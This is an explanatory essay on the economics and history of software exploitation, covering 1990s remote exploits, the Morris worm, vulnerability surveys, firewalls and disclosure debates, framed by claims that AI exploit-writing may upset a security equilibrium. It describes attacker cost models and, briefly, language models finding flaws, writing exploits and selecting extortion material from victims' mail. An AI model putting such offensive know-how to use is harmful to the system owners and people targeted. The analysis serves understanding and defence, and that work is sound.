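# How easily software can be attacked, and how that shapes security: remote exploits in the 1990s, the Internet worms, and AI

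## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the idea of a security equilibrium

Software security is the work of keeping people from making computers do things the owners have not allowed. Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read private files, stop a service or take over a machine. The harm depends partly on how many mistakes there are and partly on how much skill, time and money it takes to find and exploit one. These requirements have changed since the early days of the Internet, and the habits of attackers and defenders have changed with them.

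In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model that could find flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that since the move to the Internet in the early 2000s, the world had spent twenty years in "a relatively stable security equilibrium". They said that attacks had grown more sophisticated but kept the same form as in 2006, and that language models that find and exploit flaws on a large scale could upset this equilibrium. They did not measure how stable it had been, and they were writing for a company that sells language models.

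Two of the same researchers had made a similar but narrower claim a year earlier. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) called the landscape of attack and defence "relatively stable for the past decade". They meant that attackers chose software with many users and then did the same generic thing to every victim, typically locking their files and asking for a ransom. The two papers differ on whether the stable period lasted ten years or twenty, and on whether the choice of targets or the general shape of attacks was stable. These claims need to be separated before anyone can test them.

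### The basic terms

A hypothetical printer, sold to a hundred thousand offices, accepts documents over the Internet. Its programmer forgot to check the length of a document's title, so someone can take control of the printer by sending a specially written title that is too long. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. A program that uses such a title to take control of the printer is an *exploit*. It is a *remote exploit* because it works over a network, even from another continent, against a machine on which the sender has no account.

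A flaw is a *zero-day* until the maker fixes it, whether or not the maker knows it exists. Once the maker releases a corrected version of the software, called a *patch*, the flaw becomes an *n-day*, which is publicly known but can still be exploited on machines that have not installed the patch. The time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine is the *patch gap*. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to n-days, and point out that a patch shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was.

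Suppose the exploit also makes each captured printer look for other printers of the same model and send them the same title. After the first printer, it spreads without anyone directing it. This is a *worm*, or more exactly an *exploit worm*, since other worms spread by tricking people into opening them.

The printer's flaw belongs to a class called *memory corruption*. A running program stores its data in a long row of memory cells. Some of them hold the document's title, and nearby cells may hold data that controls what the program does next. If the program copies in a title longer than the space set aside for it, the excess overwrites the neighbouring cells. Often the program simply crashes. An attacker who knows the layout well enough can sometimes choose the excess so that the program follows the attacker's instructions instead, and much of an exploit writer's skill lies in making this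 work. A *mitigation* leaves the flaw in place but makes this kind of takeover harder. Many newer programming languages check lengths automatically, but most operating systems and web browsers were written in C and C++, which do not.

Another kind of flaw is a logic bug, where the program runs as written but the code breaks the intended rules. For example, a login page might admit a visitor who has no password. Automatic tools are good at catching memory errors because the program visibly does something forbidden at some point. Logic bugs are harder for them to catch because they don't produce such a visible violation.

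A suspected flaw is also far from a working exploit, and even a thousand suspected flaws may not give an attacker control of a system under real conditions. News reports tend to blur the stages in between. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes four: a candidate report, which is only a suspicion; an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed; an exploitable vulnerability, which has a credible route of attack; and an exploit chain, which combines flaws and techniques to gain control under real conditions.

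### What "equilibrium" can mean

In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In security, the term is used more loosely for a lasting state in which attackers and defenders have little reason to change what they do, given the effort and money involved. For example, software distributors commonly rush out a patch only if attackers are already using the flaw, and leave other fixes for the next regular release. Carlini and colleagues, who describe this practice, say that turning a published fix into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. A short wait is tolerable when exploits take that long to develop, but it is a bad choice if an attacker needs only a few hours.

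Nobody appears to have derived the twenty-year equilibrium from a formal model, and researchers who do use mathematics give "equilibrium" a narrower meaning. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) used it for the point at which a thief who automates break-ins should stop adding victims. Each further victim adds loot but also raises the risk of losing everything stolen so far. If every victim holds the same amount and raises that risk by one in a thousand, the thief should stop at about 500 victims under their formula.

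*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models attacker and defender together. The defender first decides how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw, which the defender may find first. The attacker gives up altogether when the defender's speed at finding flaws, multiplied by its speed at ending break-ins, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the value of a break-in to the attacker, times the attacker's productivity at searching, divided by the cost of the attacker's effort. A tool that doubles the attacker's productivity therefore doubles the threshold, and to keep the attacker out, the defender must double one speed or raise both by about 40%.

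*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to deploy, with a fixed entry cost for the attacker. In this model, when the defender deploys more AI, the attacker has a reason to deploy more too, because the attacker's AI then has more defence to erode.

These are contests between one attacker and one defender. The claim about the past twenty years covers many attackers and defenders with different aims and budgets, and "equilibrium" there is best read as a loose description of habits that suited their costs.

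### Why most weak systems go unattacked

Any account of those habits has to explain why careless people mostly come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley (2011) of Microsoft, illustrates this puzzle with figures from around 2010. One report had found that 80% of users ran an unpatched version of Flash, then a common browser add-on, and in a survey 90% reused passwords across accounts. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, far more users should have had accounts hijacked.

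The weakest-link picture imagines one attacker patiently studying one victim, and there are not enough attackers for that. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, did the division: with two billion people online, even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one. An attacker who wants to reach many people has to try one method on a crowd, and has to pay for the failures as well as the successes. Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected return from a crowd of N users as

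(1 − s) × (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_N g_N) − C(N)

where p is the chance that the method works on a particular user, g is the gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of reaching all N. Unless this comes out above zero, the attack is not worth repeating, however easy some of the individual victims would have been.

Their example is a bank customer who has $100 in an account and uses the dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank user name for 1%. One person in a million then meets all three conditions. If a hundred attackers try this and share the proceeds, each earns one dollar per million people tried. The customer with the bad password is safer because most other customers chose differently, which leaves attackers little to gain.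 Herley's general point is that most assets escape because nobody targets them, not because they are impregnable.

This reassuring picture fits software flaws less well than passwords. Passwords differ from person to person, but a hundred thousand identical printers share the same flaw, and whoever finds it can use it on all of them. Schechter and Smith had already pointed out that a company is not safe merely because breaking in would cost more than its own data are worth, since a thief can profit from every organisation that runs the same product.

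### When an attack pays

A simple condition brings these ideas together. An attack on many machines pays when

N × p × v > F + N × c

N is the number of reachable machines that still have the flaw, p is the chance of success on each, and v is the value of each success to the attacker. F is the fixed cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and c is the cost per target, including the work of choosing it and turning access into money. Carlini and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same calculation, but fold c into the profit per victim.

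Suppose v is $300 and p is one half, so that a target brings in $150 on average. If the attacker has to spend $200 worth of working time on each target, he loses an average of $50 per target, and a larger N only increases the loss. If automation reduces c to $1, he gains an average of $149 per target. An exploit that cost $20,000 then pays for itself after 135 targets, and one that cost $2,000 does so after 14.

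The per-target cost, c, determines whether an attack can be profitable at all, and the fixed cost, F, determines how many targets it needs. Automated spreading lowers c because captured machines are used to attack others. People who expect AI to upset the balance say it lowers F, and Anthropic has reported producing one exploit for under $2,000. A fall in F matters most for obscure software. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2025 that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less. Attackers therefore had little reason to target small programs. With the invented figures, attacking a product on 50 reachable machines is unprofitable if the exploit costs $20,000 but profitable if it costs $2,000.

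AI might lower c too. Schechter and Smith contrasted a careful thief, who surveys one victim at a time and takes the most valuable things, with an automated thief, who attacks many victims at once but takes only what a program can recognise. A language model could do the careful thief's work at closer to the automated thief's cost by reading each victim's mail and picking out what that person would pay to keep private. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They also rated models below human experts at finding flaws, but that judgement was out of date within a year.

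The condition is easy to misuse because its terms are hard to know. For an ordinary home computer, $300 is a very high estimate of v. Herley cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or less than 20 cents each. If v is 15 cents, p is still one half and c is one cent, a $20,000 exploit needs more than 300,000 targets to break even.

F includes several costs. Pesoli and colleagues add up the cost of generating suspicions, checking them and proving that they matter, then divide the total by the number that survive. For example, if one in ten of 1,000 suspicions is a real vulnerability, and one in ten of those is exploitable, ten remain. If the list cost $10,000 to generate and the rest of the work cost $40,000, each of the ten cost $5,000. If the list were free, each would still cost $4,000. Pesoli and colleagues built this calculation for defenders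 and say it is not a full theory of the market, but it also applies to attackers, who must still pay to turn cheap suspicions into working exploits.

The condition also describes only a single moment, and attacks change its terms because each use of an exploit may reveal it. In Schechter and Smith's model of the careful thief, a one-in-twenty chance of exposure per theft gives an exploit an average life of twenty thefts, and monitoring that doubles the chance halves the expected takings. Patching reduces N, mitigations lower p or raise F, and good backups lower v, since a victim with copies doesn't have to pay to get the files back.

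The value v does not have to be money either. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, who were a large part of the population in the early years. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that amateurs seeking amusement or bragging rights were behind many early intrusions, because there was no easy way to make money from them. In January 2003 the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the Internet for a week because of the SQL Slammer worm, and he put the damage in the millions of dollars. The worm carried no malicious payload, so it had no means of making money for its author. For such people v stands for reputation or amusement, and F may be close to zero if they enjoy the search. Their behaviour is therefore harder to predict from costs than a thief's, though they still needed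 the skill to write an exploit or access to someone else's.

The claim that AI is ending a twenty-year balance thus depends on three others. The first is that attacks were limited in the 1990s because few people could write remote exploits. The second is that the worms of 2001 to 2004 ended that state by spreading without human work for each further attack, and that a new balance followed in which defenders patched faster and exploits became harder to write. The third is that AI is now upsetting this balance by making exploits easy to write again.

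## Remote exploits in the 1990s: who could make them, and how exposed the Internet was

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* explains that it exploited flaws, including a memory corruption bug, in utility programs on machines running Unix, an operating system common at universities. The worm also guessed weak passwords. It deleted nothing, but copies piled up on the same machines until those machines could do little other work, and the disruption lasted many days. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* later called it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

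The usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the Morris worm is one guess multiplied by another. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there when people came up with it, recalls that someone guessed that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten percent of them. *The Morris Worm*, an account written for the thirtieth anniversary, gives 6,000 as an estimate for the first 24 hours. Some accounts give a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Spafford wrote only of "thousands of machines", and the evidence supports little more precision than that.

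Morris had shown that one program could disable a noticeable part of the Internet overnight. Yet no exploit worm of comparable reach appeared for more than twelve years, until Code Red in July 2001. In 1988 the US Defense Department set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to help Internet users deal with break-ins. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reviewed the center's files for 1989 to 1995 and found very few references to worms or viruses. People often reported viruses elsewhere, but a worm on the scale of 1988 would have been hard to miss, so poor records do not explain the gap.

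### How people learned to write exploits

Perhaps hardly anyone knew how to write such a program. A memory-corruption exploit has to fit the layout of the target program's memory, which differs between processors, versions of Unix and versions of the program itself. In the early 1990s, people who wanted to break in rarely had to write one. In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, a 1993 guide for administrators, Farmer and Venema reported the general belief that most break-ins succeeded because of weak passwords. They added that people knew less about the more advanced break-ins, which are much harder to detect. The CERT files give limited support to this belief about passwords: 22% of Howard's incidents mention password problems, and 10% mention Sendmail, the mail program on many Unix machines.

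Even a published weakness could go unused for years. In 1989 Steven Bellovin announced that a flaw in the Internet's basic protocols, which dated from the early 1980s, might let an intruder's machine pose as another one (spoofing). Exploits appeared only some years later (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000, *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*). In Howard's list of the most serious incidents, Internet Protocol spoofing first appears in 1995.

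Between 1994 and 1996 a handful of people published what they knew about exploits. A group called 8lgm sent advisories on Unix flaws to public mailing lists, which both administrators and intruders could read, and several of the early advisories included a working demonstration. In February 1995 Thomas Lopatic wrote to Bugtraq, a mailing list for such reports, about a memory-corruption flaw in a popular web server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). He showed that a stranger could remotely take over the machine running a website, and he included a program that did so on one make of computer.

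Later that year 8lgm disclosed a memory-corruption flaw that an attacker could reach through version 8.6.12 of Sendmail. Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, remembers a "mad scramble" afterwards. People huddled around terminals at conferences with a debugger, a tool for watching a program run step by step. They explained to one another what happens in memory when one part of a program calls another, and passed around a book on analysing Unix crashes. Ptacek, who later spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, calls what they shared "hidden knowledge". This is one participant's memory from thirty years ago, in an essay arguing that AI will soon make such skills easy to obtain, but it suggests that in 1995 even capable programmers who knew about a flaw could still need each other's help to work out how to exploit it.

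In October 1995 Mudge, a member of the Boston hacker group L0pht, put on the web some rough notes he had written to remind himself how to write memory-corruption exploits. In November 1996 the online hacker magazine *Phrack* published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" by Aleph One, the pseudonym of Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq. Lopatic had described one flaw in one program, and Mudge's notes left readers to fill in a good deal. Aleph One wrote a complete lesson, starting with how a running program organises its memory and ending with working examples. A patient reader who knew the C programming language could now learn the method alone.

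Running someone else's exploit took far less knowledge than writing one. In June 1996 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, told a congressional subcommittee that any marginally computer-literate person could quickly find the basic tools and techniques of hacking on the Internet (*Information Security*, 1996). Two weeks earlier, GAO had published a longer report with the same main title, which included a Defense Department chart showing attackers needing less knowledge as their tools improved. Its example was SATAN, a free program that checks machines for known weaknesses. Farmer and Venema had written it for administrators, but intruders used it too.

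### How many machines were open to attack

Farmer used SATAN himself to measure how exposed the web was. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) describes his survey of about 2,200 systems in November and December 1996. Most hosted the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations, which he picked from public sources such as the Yahoo search service. The rest were a random group for comparison. He ran SATAN at a modest setting and added some simple tests based on published warnings, but did not break into any of the systems. According to a newspaper report of the time, *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, he did not ask the owners for permission because he expected very few of them to answer.

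Farmer sorted the weak systems into two groups. A "red" system had a known problem that let an intruder in with a few typed commands or a widely available program. He estimated that one typical red problem, a badly configured file service, would take a slow typist 10 or 12 seconds to exploit. A "yellow" system had a less serious problem, or showed signs of a red one that he could not confirm without breaking in.

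| Type of site | Systems | Red | Yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% | 68.3% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% | 51.1% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% | 69.6% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| All prominent sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% | 64.9% |
| Random group | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.1% |

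The prominent sites did about twice as badly as the random ones. Farmer's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996) attributes this mainly to their machines doing too much. One computer would serve web pages, handle mail, exchange files and also be somebody's desktop, and every extra service gave attackers another possible way in. Farmer also blamed software makers, whose customers rarely listed security among the ten things they most wanted.

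Farmer called the percentages upper limits and said he had not meant the survey as a definitive statistical study. He had not confirmed any of the problems by exploiting them. But he had tested only for well-known weaknesses, and he guessed that more forceful methods would open another 10 to 20% of the systems, for a total of 70 to 80%.

The Defense Department actually broke into computers, which Farmer could not do. From 1992, its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) attacked the department's own computers over the Internet to test how well their operators had protected them. By the time of GAO's report, DISA had made 38,000 such attacks, of which about 24,700 (65%) had succeeded. The organisations under attack noticed 988 of the successful attacks and reported 267.

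GAO also gave an estimate that Defense may have suffered 250,000 real attacks in 1995, but this is much weaker and less useful than the 65% success rate, which doesn't depend on guesses about how many attacks went unreported. DISA produced the estimate by scaling up the number of attacks that bases had reported, using the reporting rate in the tests. Bases reported 559 attacks in 1995, and about one test attack in 142 led to a report, which implies roughly 79,000 attacks, less than a third of the published figure. Howard noticed the problem too. Extending DISA's estimate to the whole Internet gave 2.5 million attacks a year, which he cut to 700,000 after correcting the number of reported attacks. Using a separate Air Force study that put the chance of a report at one in eight, he got only 40,000.

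Farmer and DISA had looked at selected targets, but Liraz Siri, an Israeli who had just turned 18 when he published his results, tried to cover the whole Internet. InternetNews' *Israeli Teen Finds Web Full of Security Holes* reported in 1999 that he spent eight months probing nearly 36 million machines with his own scanner, looking for Unix systems with any of 18 widely known flaws, all of which had fixes. About 450,000 machines were still vulnerable, including some at banks, nuclear weapons research centres and computer security companies. The announcement, which Levy (1999) passed on to Bugtraq readers in *Internet Auditing Project*, described the scan as the work of a group and said that someone had broken into part of the group's network during the scan.

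Siri's 450,000 machines were about 1.25% of those he scanned, against 33% in Farmer's random group, but the two percentages measure different things. Siri tested for 18 specific flaws and divided by every machine he had probed, including any that did not run Unix. Farmer also counted bad configurations and suspicions. Siri's total is probably also low because the group's settings left out much of corporate America, as Jim Brenton, a security manager at the telephone company Sprint, noted in a comment circulated by Farber (1999) in *Internet Audit Project*. Brenton also objected that the group had made the scanner available to any high-school student who wanted to run a few scans.

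### How often intruders got in

Howard's figures, which come from actual break-ins, suggest that these were less frequent than the number of open machines would imply. His article summarises his thesis, *An Analysis Of Security Incidents On The Internet* (1997), for which he reconstructed 4,299 incidents from the CERT files. He defines an attack as a single attempt and an incident as a group of attacks linked by who made them, how and when, so one incident can involve a hundred sites. In 28% of the incidents the intruder gained full control of a machine, and in 24% only an ordinary user's account. Another 38% were attempts to get in that gained neither.

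The number of incidents grew by between 41% and 62% a year until 1994, then fell slightly in 1995. Growth in all incidents, measured by the average number of sites involved per day, lagged about 7% behind growth in the number of machines connected to the Internet.

CERT knew only what people told it, so Howard had to estimate how much it had missed. He reasoned that one incident usually consists of many attacks, and that a single report is enough to bring the incident to light. If each attack has a chance r of being reported, an incident of *a* attacks comes to light with probability

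1 − (1 − r)^a

If r is one in 140, DISA's pessimistic figure, an incident of ten attacks has about a 7% chance of being reported to CERT, and one of a thousand attacks is almost certain to be. Given the roughly 1,200 incidents on record for 1995, the true number would have been about 17,350 if every incident had involved ten attacks, and about 1,200 if all had been large. His methods gave totals between 1,200 and 22,800.

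Howard used the upper end of that range to calculate that a typical site was involved in at most about one incident a year, and a typical machine in at most about one every 45 years. Most incidents were minor. At one site that reported everything to CERT, only 7% involved an intruder taking full control. If other sites were similar, an intruder would take over a given machine about once in 540 years, while its hard disk would fail about once in 75 years. He concluded that simple precautions, such as good passwords and backups, were enough for most people.

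The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes attacks come to light independently of one another. An administrator who never looks at the logs is as likely to miss the tenth attack as the first, and the DISA tests suggest that many administrators were like that. Small, quiet intrusions may therefore have been much more common than Howard thought. His conclusion about large incidents is safer, because the 25 most severe in the files involved 164 sites on average, and one alert person at any of those sites could have reported the incident. None of the incidents in the files was tremendously destructive.

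In the Defense Department's best-known case of the period, two hackers broke into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State, more than 150 times in March and April 1994. They controlled its support systems for several days and copied research data, and the Air Force took at least three days to notice. The clean-up cost over $500,000 at the laboratory alone. The Air Force admitted in its own report, which GAO quotes, that there was no lasting damage only because the intruders chose not to cause any, and that its staff could not have stopped them from bringing down the network.

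### The life of a vulnerability

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, were among the first to measure when attackers start exploiting a particular flaw, which surveys of exposed machines and counts of break-ins don't show. They divided a flaw's life into stages. It is born when software containing it goes into use, and someone later discovers it and discloses it to others. After that it may be corrected, become widely known and be "scripted", in any order. By scripting they meant anything that made the attack simple enough for people with little or no skill to carry out, whether a ready-made program or a set of instructions. A flaw dies when the number of machines it can affect becomes insignificant.

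They then searched the CERT records for 1996 to 1999 for the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents, and read each case to confirm that an intruder had used the flaw to break in. The oldest flaw was in phf, a small program included with two popular web servers that let visitors search a directory of names and telephone numbers. It did not fully check what visitors typed, so they could enter commands that the machine would run. Jennifer Myers described the flaw on Bugtraq on 5 February 1996, and within weeks IBM, CERT and its Australian counterpart had explained how to fix it. The first known script for exploiting it appeared in June. Intrusions did not increase significantly until August, six months after the fix, and they continued until November 1998.

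Exploiting phf took no special skill. An attacker needed only a web address, and ordinary search engines could find machines that ran the program. Most intruders still waited for a script. The script only fetched the machine's password file, and most intruders did nothing more, although the flaw let them run any command. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign that the intruders were running a tool they did not understand.

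The second case was IMAP, a mail service with two memory-corruption flaws. David Sacerdote of Secure Networks disclosed the first on 2 March 1997, together with a fix, and a script followed on 1 May. The University of Washington, which wrote the software, announced a fix for the other on 10 July 1998 without saying exactly what was wrong. Six days later an anonymous message to Bugtraq gave the details, and its sender released a script the same day. The CERT records rarely show which flaw an intruder used, but a graph of the intrusions has two humps, one after each disclosure. By then, some attackers were searching for vulnerable machines with scans that covered several million addresses. The third case was a flaw in BIND, software that translates Internet names into numerical addresses. CERT made it public on 8 April 1998, and a script appeared almost two months later.

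In each case the patch came out before the script, and most of the intrusions came after both. Almost all the victims could have avoided the break-in by installing the patch. Reports of intrusions bunched in the early months after a script's release and then tailed off slowly. Browne and colleagues, who had all three of the earlier study's authors among them, had expected intrusions to build up slowly as news of a flaw spread and to fall away as people installed the patch.

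Browne and colleagues found that one formula described all three waves:

C = I + S × √M

C is the total number of incidents reported so far, and M is the number of months since attacks on the flaw began. I and S are constants fitted separately to each flaw's reports. I sets the starting level, and S shows how severe the wave is.

Suppose that CERT has received 60 reports about a new flaw after one month and 110 after four. The square root of M has gone from 1 to 2 and the total has risen by 50, so S is 50 and I is 10. The formula then predicts a total of 160 after nine months and 210 after sixteen. After the first month, the next 50 reports take three months to arrive, the 50 after that take five, and the 50 after that take seven. The predicted rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the formula cannot be used to predict how long a wave of incidents will last. Browne and colleagues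 proposed it so that an organisation like CERT could use the first few months of reports to judge how many staff a new flaw would need.

They checked it against newer flaws in two other Unix programs, and the two largest of these waves seemed to fit as well. That is encouraging but not strong proof, because running totals can only go up, so they look smooth and are easy to fit even when the monthly numbers vary widely. There was little else to compare the result with. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a later paper on the value of looking for flaws, Rescorla called the work of Browne and colleagues the major exception to a general lack of data on what happens after disclosure.

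In both studies, victims chose whether to report, and they may have stopped when a flaw became old news, which would make a wave seem to fade sooner than it did. The choice of cases is a more serious limit, because Arbaugh and colleagues picked the flaws with the most incidents and so could not say how many other flaws had a script that hardly anyone used. Their data support the claim that the large waves of the 1990s came after scripts, but not that a script was enough to start one.

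### What kept attacks down

The Internet of the 1990s escaped worse harm even though its software was insecure. DISA broke into Defense Department computers in two out of three attempts, and Farmer estimated that almost a third of prominent websites could be broken into with a few typed commands. Patches helped less than they could have because many owners took months or years to install them.

Lack of skill explains more, since until about 1995 very few people could turn a memory-corruption flaw into a remote exploit, and in the years that followed large numbers of intruders still depended on scripts written by a few people. But most break-ins did not need a memory-corruption exploit. Passwords were the most common weakness in Howard's files, and anyone with a web browser could exploit the phf flaw. If attackers had lacked only the ability to write exploits, they would have used these easier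 methods much more than they did.

At first, the Internet's small size limited how many machines an exploit could reach. An exploit that worked on a tenth of the Internet in 1988 reached about 6,000 machines. By 1999 there were at least 36 million machines, but they were not all open to the same attack. Siri's 450,000 vulnerable machines had 18 flaws between them. If each machine had only one, each flaw affected an average of 25,000 machines, and these ran different versions of Unix on different processors. N, the number of machines that one exploit could reach in the condition for a profitable attack, was therefore far smaller than the number of insecure machines.

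The value of each success, v, was also small. A person who broke into a thousand ordinary machines in 1996 gained disk space and perhaps a reputation. Farmer stressed that someone who broke into a bank's website could not steal money, because the site was little more than an advertisement. In the minority of CERT incidents where Howard could tell what the intruder did with the access, the most common result was theft of service, mostly the use of someone else's file server, often to exchange pirated software. Healey mentions exceptions such as Vladimir Levin's theft of $10 million from Citibank in 1994 and a few long espionage cases, but adds that operations by state agencies were rare.

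The absence of a second Morris worm fits a lack of motive better than a lack of skill. Aleph One's lesson was published in November 1996, scripts for common flaws were circulating that year, and by 1998 attackers were scanning millions of addresses at a time. People had the means to build a large exploit worm for at least three years before one appeared. A worm earned its author no money and drew a good deal of police attention, and a US court had convicted Morris in 1990. Nobody has measured how much these things mattered to the people who could have written one. At the end of 1996, Farmer described intruders as "generally benign" so far, but feared that this would become the exception once there was money on public networks.

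## The security norms of the 1990s

Network administrators in the 1990s knew that their machines had many security flaws, and most did not try to fix them all. They guarded the connection to the Internet and installed patches when it was convenient. This made sense while few people could write exploits and most intruders did little damage.

### Firewalls and the machines behind them

Around the time of the Morris worm, a check of 1,300 machines inside AT&T's Bell Labs found that more than 300 had at least one well-known security hole. In *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, Cheswick (1990) blamed neglect, because computers had spread to people's desks and a researcher might install an operating system and then forget about it. AT&T protected these machines by connecting them to the Internet through a single gateway computer, which passed mail and a few other services to them.

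The gateway kept the Morris worm out because it ran neither of the two network programs that the worm exploited. AT&T was also lucky that the worm did not cross its second, unguarded link to the outside in time. Cheswick called the arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", and realised that a worm that infected the gateway could have gone on to the machines inside. He replaced the gateway with two computers. An intruder who took over the outer one could reach only three services on the inner one. This made file transfers slower for users.

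A barrier of this kind is called a firewall. Cheswick and Bellovin (1994) justified firewalls with a mock proof in the *Introduction* to their book on the subject. All programs have bugs, so programs that matter for security have security bugs. A program that nobody runs can do no harm, so exposed machines should run as few programs as possible. Ordinary computers run too many, and the only solution is to isolate them. In a talk the same year, later reissued as *Firewalls*, Bellovin described firewalls as "a network response to a host security problem". A host is any computer on the network. NIST, the US standards agency, took the same view in *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* (1994), which has a section headed "Host-based Security Does Not Scale".

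Firewalls were attractive partly because they saved money. Securing every computer costs more with each one added, and the work starts again with each new flaw, while one firewall covers them all. *Firewall Gateways* (1994), another chapter of Cheswick and Bellovin's book, suggests that a large company would consider $30,000 of hardware cheap insurance. For the 1,300 machines at Bell Labs, that would have been about $23 each. Universities had less to protect and often believed in open access. Cheswick and Bellovin traced 90% of the probes against their network to such open communities.

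A firewall works only if all traffic must pass through it and everything inside can be trusted. Bellovin later commented on his slides that these conditions no longer hold. They were easier to meet in 1994, because laptops were rare and few companies had Internet links to one another. Even then, a firewall had to let mail through, so it could do little about a flaw in the mail program.

People felt little urgency to patch machines behind a firewall. Cheswick and Bellovin described departmental machines that someone had unpacked, plugged in and then ignored, and on which bugs were considered worth fixing only if they bothered the users. This was tempting because takeovers were rare. Howard estimated one full takeover per machine every 540 years. If cleaning up took 40 hours, the average loss was between four and five minutes per machine a year, or about 45 minutes if break-ins were ten times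 as common as he thought. Installing one patch could easily take longer, and might stop something else from working.

This calculation leaves out the harm to other people. Networked machines often trusted one another, so an intruder who broke into a neglected computer could move on to a more important one that belonged to someone else.

Software makers faced similar incentives. Many shipped machines with insecure settings because, as Cheswick and Bellovin put it, they were aiming at the "easy-to-use" market. A customer would notice on the first day if file sharing was switched off, but might never learn that an intruder had got in because it was switched on.

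### Who should hear about a flaw

In the early 1990s the CERT Coordination Center kept the details of flaws from the public. Paul Vixie, a programmer who defended the practice, described it in April 1994 on the Bugtraq mailing list. Someone who noticed intruders using a hole told CERT, which told the software makers. Some of them wrote a patch and others ignored the report. CERT then announced the hole and where to find the patches, but not how the hole worked. This suited a time when few people could write exploits, because a vague warning was of little use to an intruder who couldn't work out the rest.

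The weakness of CERT's approach was the delay. In *Re: Pro Disclosure*, Gream (1994) replied to Vixie that intruders kept using a hole while CERT waited. His example was a sniffer, a program that records what passes over a network, including passwords. He said CERT had known about it for roughly 18 months and warned the public only when its use "had reached plague proportions". The 18 months is his own estimate, but the example is a good one because a warning would have helped administrators even without a patch.

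Scott Chasin had founded Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 to avoid such delays. Anyone could post, and until June 1995 no moderator checked the messages first, according to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers who became security professionals. People at NASA and the University of Florida exchanged messages with hackers. In its welcome message, Bugtraq (1995) promised new subscribers detailed discussion of Unix holes, including how to exploit them, but added that the list was not about breaking into systems.

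The best argument for this policy, which became known as full disclosure, was that secrecy mainly kept defenders ignorant. If intruders already had an exploit, they learned little when it was published, while administrators could use it to test their own machines and switch off the faulty service at once. Supporters also said software makers would not fix flaws unless someone embarrassed them.

In 1997, public embarrassment got Microsoft to talk to its critics within months, but at first changed little else. In March the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator rights on a Windows NT machine extract its scrambled passwords. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. By July, after months of public criticism, one of its marketing directors was saying that hackers "do a service", and some of its staff had met three of the critics for dinner in Las Vegas.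 Mudge of the L0pht, one of the three, said he had nearly walked out because the Microsoft people did not understand the problem.

Bugtraq's readers disagreed about how much to publish. Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, reported 25 replies to an informal survey. Seven people wanted full disclosure after a delay or in stages, three wanted everything published except trivial exploits, and three wanted full disclosure and mentioned no such limits. Two opposed it, two preferred partial disclosure, and the other eight were undecided or gave no preference. Such a small group of volunteers cannot represent the profession, but a compromise was already their most popular choice. Five years later, an article in the magazine of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, defined full disclosure as not including publishing specific exploits (USENIX, 1999).

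Marcus Ranum, who had worked on one of the first commercial firewalls, argued against disclosure in *the network police blotter*, his column in the same magazine. He wrote that the case for disclosure ignored ordinary users, who suffered attacks from "armies of script-kiddies", unskilled people running other people's exploits. He also distrusted the motives of those who published flaws. In 1999 he complained that former intruders were now selling their services for $400 an hour, and he advised readers to ask whether the person announcing a flaw also sold the remedy (Goerzen, 2024, *Visions of (In)Security*).

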